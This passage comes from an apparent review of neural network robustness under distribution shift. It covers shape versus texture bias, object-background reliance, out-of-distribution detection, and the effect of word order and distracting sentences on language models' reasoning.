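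Repainting also makes the training images more varied, which might help whether or not the network learns about shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape from the effect of variety. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, adding images showing only objects' edges, repainted versions of these edge images, or other mixtures. All the networks scored about 87% on clean photographs, so none started with an advantage.

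| Images added in training | Shape chosen, out of 100 conflicting images | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edges | 46 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edges | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edges, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edges blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.04 across the six networks. Adding edge images made a network choose shape four times as often but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted images. Only the network with no added images chose shape less often than the most robust network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles made the networks robust and that the preference for shape was mostly a by-product.

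They also found that ordinary training had produced features that the networks hardly used. Adjusting only the scale and offset of a normally trained network's internal features on blurred images raised its accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same adjustment on repainted photographs raised the number of times it chose shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, where a network had learned what the birds look like but gave the background more weight.

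### Newer measures of shape

The images with conflicting cues have turned out to be a poor test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture in these images often covers the background as well as the object, and carries traces of the shape of the object it was taken from. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

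Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of evidence at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Pieces shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Pieces shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
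|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT, a transformer for images | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but nearly three quarters when small parts such as eyes or wheels were cut up. It seems to have relied mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with better training was far less sensitive to cutting up small parts, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

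The best cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on other kinds of images, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Repeating patterns largely define fields and residential areas, so texture is legitimate evidence for identifying them.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticise the shape score itself, because a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 8% and 2%. They built a new test with separate images for shape and texture, and measured how highly each network ranked the right class. Adversarial training appeared to increase the preference for shape on the older images, but on the new ones it had no significant effect on preference and did not make networks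 respond more strongly to either cue.

By this measure, large recent image models prefer shape. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in every version they tested of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels). Among these models, and among 32 versions of ResNet-50, the networks that responded more to both shape and texture were also more accurate on ImageNet. This suggests that a network does best with both kinds of evidence, although accuracy was measured without a distribution shift. Smaller networks may still prefer texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet mostly followed texture, and adding guidance from language moved them markedly towards shape, although this test also used images with conflicting cues.

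Models that prefer shape sometimes perform better under shift. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a method that first teaches a network about shape significantly improved accuracy on 17 shifted image sets. Given Mummadi and colleagues' results, however, attributing such a gain to shape requires a control that changes the training images just as much without teaching shape.

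### Rearranging the same pieces

Shuffling a photograph reveals little about whether a person or model can use wide context if the pieces are recognisable by themselves. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy with a 3 × 3 shuffle, even though they can see how an object's parts fit together. A better test needs pieces whose meaning depends on their arrangement.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make such pieces. In one pair, the same sixteen squares form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model that adds up evidence from each square regardless of position gives both pictures the same answer, so it can't get both right. Doshi and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if a model recognised both pictures. With nine classes, guessing succeeds about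 1% of the time.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pairs recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captioned images | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The second and third models have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but one recognised more than three times as many pairs as the other. Ordinary accuracy therefore does not show how much a model uses the arrangement of parts. The older shape score does not show this either, since training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised that score but hardly changed the number of pairs recognised.

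Patches in a transformer exchange information through attention, and Doshi and colleagues blocked some of these exchanges in DINOv2's middle layers. When patches could draw only on others one or two steps away, the model recognised far fewer pairs. Blocking the nearby patches and keeping the distant ones barely changed the number it recognised, so DINOv2 solves the task with long-range interactions.

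Those interactions do not appear to make models fragile. Across 86 models, the share of pairs recognised correlated with robustness to noise (0.81) and with reliance on the object instead of its background (0.76). The older shape score correlated less strongly with both (0.62 and 0.32).

These correlations do not prove that wide context protects a model. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, Doshi and colleagues did not subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy. The highest-scoring models were also trained on much larger image collections, which may include many noisy images. Still, if long-range interactions were a major source of fragility, the correlation with noise robustness should have been negative.

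Models trained with captions did well on both shuffled photographs and rearranged pieces. Apparently they can use local details when the arrangement is wrong and rely on the arrangement when the details are ambiguous.

### Objects and their backgrounds

For a network, "context" includes both how a cat's ears relate to its body and how the cat relates to a sofa. The first relation is part of what makes the animal a cat, so rearranging its parts may make it something else. The second can be useful evidence, but it can change, as when the cat is on a beach, without changing what the animal is.

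Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, studied when backgrounds help and when they mislead. They pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes and gave each class one usual type of scene. Objects appeared on their usual scene in 90% of one set of training images and 70% of another. One test paired objects and scenes at random, and a second always used the usual scene but blurred or otherwise corrupted the object. They also made an easier version with plain coloured backgrounds.

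| Background | New images like the training data (%) | Random backgrounds (%) | Corrupted objects, usual backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 72.3 | 35.4 | 71.9 |
| Colours | 87.2 | 29.1 | 95.2 |

Networks given ordinary training lost half or more of their accuracy when the backgrounds were swapped. They did not need a clear object when the background was the usual one. On coloured backgrounds, they did even better with corrupted objects than on ordinary test images, because the colour now always matched the class.

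Ying and colleagues trained 170 networks on each version, using various methods. Networks that did better on random backgrounds tended to do worse on corrupted objects, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Earlier researchers had tested methods designed to find invariant features only on misleading backgrounds. Most of these methods lowered accuracy on corrupted objects.

A simple additive model produces the same trade-off. Suppose a network chooses between two classes. A clear object adds 4 to the log-odds of the right class, and a blurred one adds 0.2. The background adds or subtracts 1 in a network that weights it lightly and 5 in one that weights it heavily. The table shows the probability each network assigns to the right class.

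| Image | Little weight on background | A lot of weight on background |
|---|---|---|
| Clear object, misleading background | 95% | 27% |
| Blurred object, usual background | 77% | 99% |

When the background has a small weight, it decides the answer only if the object is unclear, so the model handles both situations without any interaction between object and background. Like the networks tested on Waterbirds, the network with the large weight fails on the misleading background because it relies too much on the background, not because it uses a complex interaction.

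For the weights to work this way, the network has to keep information about the object separate from information about the background. Ying and colleagues measured this separation in several ways, such as changing the object and checking how much the part of the network's features that normally represents the background also changed. They then predicted each network's average accuracy over the two shifted tests. Ordinary accuracy and training method explained 51% of the variation for colours and 70% for scenes. Adding the separation measures raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

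They also rotated the internal features of ten normally trained networks so that object and background overlapped more. With scenes, accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, while accuracy on corrupted objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. More overlap therefore lowered accuracy where the background was misleading and raised it where the background was reliable. The average of the two accuracies fell slightly, from 62.8% to 61.4%.

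That experiment does not show that increasing separation would help. In another experiment, Ying and colleagues increased separation by adding training images with random backgrounds and others with the object blacked out. On scenes, this raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 35.4% to 36.8% and on corrupted objects from 71.9% to 73.9%. On colours, it raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 29.1% to 43.0% but lowered accuracy on corrupted objects from 95.2% to 92.0%. The added images also directly trained the networks in how much to rely on a background, so the gains may not have come from separation.

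These results fit Brady and colleagues' proposal that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. A network may need long-range interactions to recognise an object but use the background in a simple way. A penalty on all long-range interactions could then weaken the useful ones without reducing reliance on the background, because the penalty would not apply to a first-order background cue.

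### Recognising that an image is unfamiliar

Complex interactions have one clear use under distribution shift, which is to help detect unfamiliar images. *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cheng, Jiang and Li, 2025) examines how networks tell these images from familiar ones. A detector scores each image, and people can then reject images whose scores suggest that they come from a different source.

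Cheng and colleagues compared normally trained networks with networks trained by four methods that improve detection. All four methods increased the share of interactions that join more than about three quarters of the inputs and reduced the share that join fewer than a quarter. None of the methods was designed to have this effect.

Cheng and colleagues then suppressed either high-order or low-order interactions with a training term similar to the one Deng and colleagues used to steer their networks. The table shows how often a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance level.

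| Training data and network | Normal (%) | High orders suppressed (%) | Low orders suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 89.1 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 89.0 | 70.2 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 51.5 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 76.9 | 54.5 | 73.9 |

Suppressing high-order interactions lowered detection by 15 to 27 points, while suppressing low-order ones changed it by at most 3. Cheng and colleagues suggest that low-order interactions often represent details found everywhere, such as a patch of blue sky, while high-order ones are more specific to familiar images. But the training term also changes a network's confidence, as it did in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Detectors often rely on confidence, so this change may explain some of the drop in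 detection.

Detecting a shift is also a different task from predicting correctly under it. Suppose a network trained on clear photographs of cars and trucks is given foggy ones. If fog doesn't change its output, the network may classify every vehicle correctly, but its output can't be used to detect the fog. A network whose features are completely disrupted by fog may misclassify every vehicle and still detect fog very well. In most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, no prediction could have been correct. For example, a network trained on animals and vehicles received photographs of house numbers.

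The result is therefore compatible with the claim that high-order interactions are fragile. When an interaction breaks down easily on unfamiliar images, the breakdown helps detect those images but also makes the interaction a poor basis for prediction. Removing such interactions might make predictions more stable but errors harder to notice.

### Word overlap and word order

To understand a sentence, a model has to combine its words with their order and grammatical roles. HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests whether a model does this or relies on a simpler cue. As in MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

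Networks trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a widely used language model at the time, mostly predicted that such sentences did follow. Word overlap had been a good cue in MultiNLI because sentences there that share most of their words usually do follow from each other.

The overlap cue is itself an interaction, because a match requires the same word in both sentences, but each match involves only two words. To determine who paid whom, a model must combine the nouns, the verb, "was", "by" and their order. The networks tested on HANS relied on an unreliable low-order interaction instead of the higher-order one that the task required. Limiting them to simpler interactions would not have corrected that.

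Shuffling words tests the same weakness less precisely. Thang Pham and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT-based classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers on many standard language tasks after the words were randomly shuffled. The classifiers hardly needed word order on those tasks, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reader can also guess that a review containing "dreadful", "boring" and "waste" is negative whatever the order. As with shuffled photographs, the informative cases are those where a new arrangement changes the correct answer, and HANS contains such cases.

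### Irrelevant sentences, rewording and changed numbers

Researchers often test newer language models by making small changes to arithmetic problems. An example problem is "A shop sells 4 boxes of pens with 6 pens in each. How many pens does it sell?" The table shows three changes to this problem and a possible mistake for each.

| Change | Right answer | Possible wrong answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
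| The shopkeeper has a different name | 24 | 20 | Lets the name affect the calculation |
| Each box weighs 3 kilograms | 24 | 72 | Combines an irrelevant number with the others |
| Each box holds 7 pens | 28 | 24 | Ignores the new number and repeats a familiar answer |

The model uses an interaction it should have ignored in the first two rows, and in the third it ignores one it needed, because the answer depends on the product of two numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier tests of both kinds, some adding irrelevant numbers and others changing the numbers that matter.

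The irrelevant sentence can be very short. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats an example from 2023 in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. A language model solved this problem but failed when an extra sentence compared Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years earlier.

*DAGGER* (2026) measures the effect of distracting information on newer models, using mathematics problems in Bengali. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems when distractors were added. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question, and produced error rates of 46% to 94%. These quantities could plausibly belong in the calculation, so the models had trouble telling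 which quantity belonged to whom.

Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as standard models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost only 3.2 points on another set, but its original score was just 26.4%.

More capable models can be less distractible. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested Llama 2 models on problems with irrelevant numbers added to the text. On the more complex problems, only the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, clearly got worse. On simple problems, size made no consistent difference. If a greater capacity for complex interactions were the main cause of distraction, the larger models should have declined more on the complex problems.

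*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests rewording with 677 pairs of problems that differ only in names or number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the reworded version. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 originals, then fails 6 of those after rewording but solves 6 others that it had failed before. Its flip rate is 7.5% (6 of 80), but its accuracy is still 80%. Flips therefore show that wording affects the model's answers, but the change in accuracy is needed to tell whether it does worse overall.

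Extra text can also make a model ignore an interaction it needs, as when it overlooks a necessary number in a long passage. This is the opposite of multiplying by the weight of a box, which uses an interaction the model should have left out. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes misleading sentences from padding, which is on topic but unnecessary. It cites earlier findings that models reason less well as the input grows, even when it is far below the context limit, and often miss information in the middle.

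A model can't avoid the second error just by learning to ignore weights, because some questions depend on them. If the question about the 4 boxes asks for the total weight instead of the number of pens, the model must multiply 4 by 3 kilograms to get 12 kilograms, and ignore the 6 pens per box. Which numbers should interact depends on the question, so the model needs a higher-order interaction that includes the question as well as the numbers.
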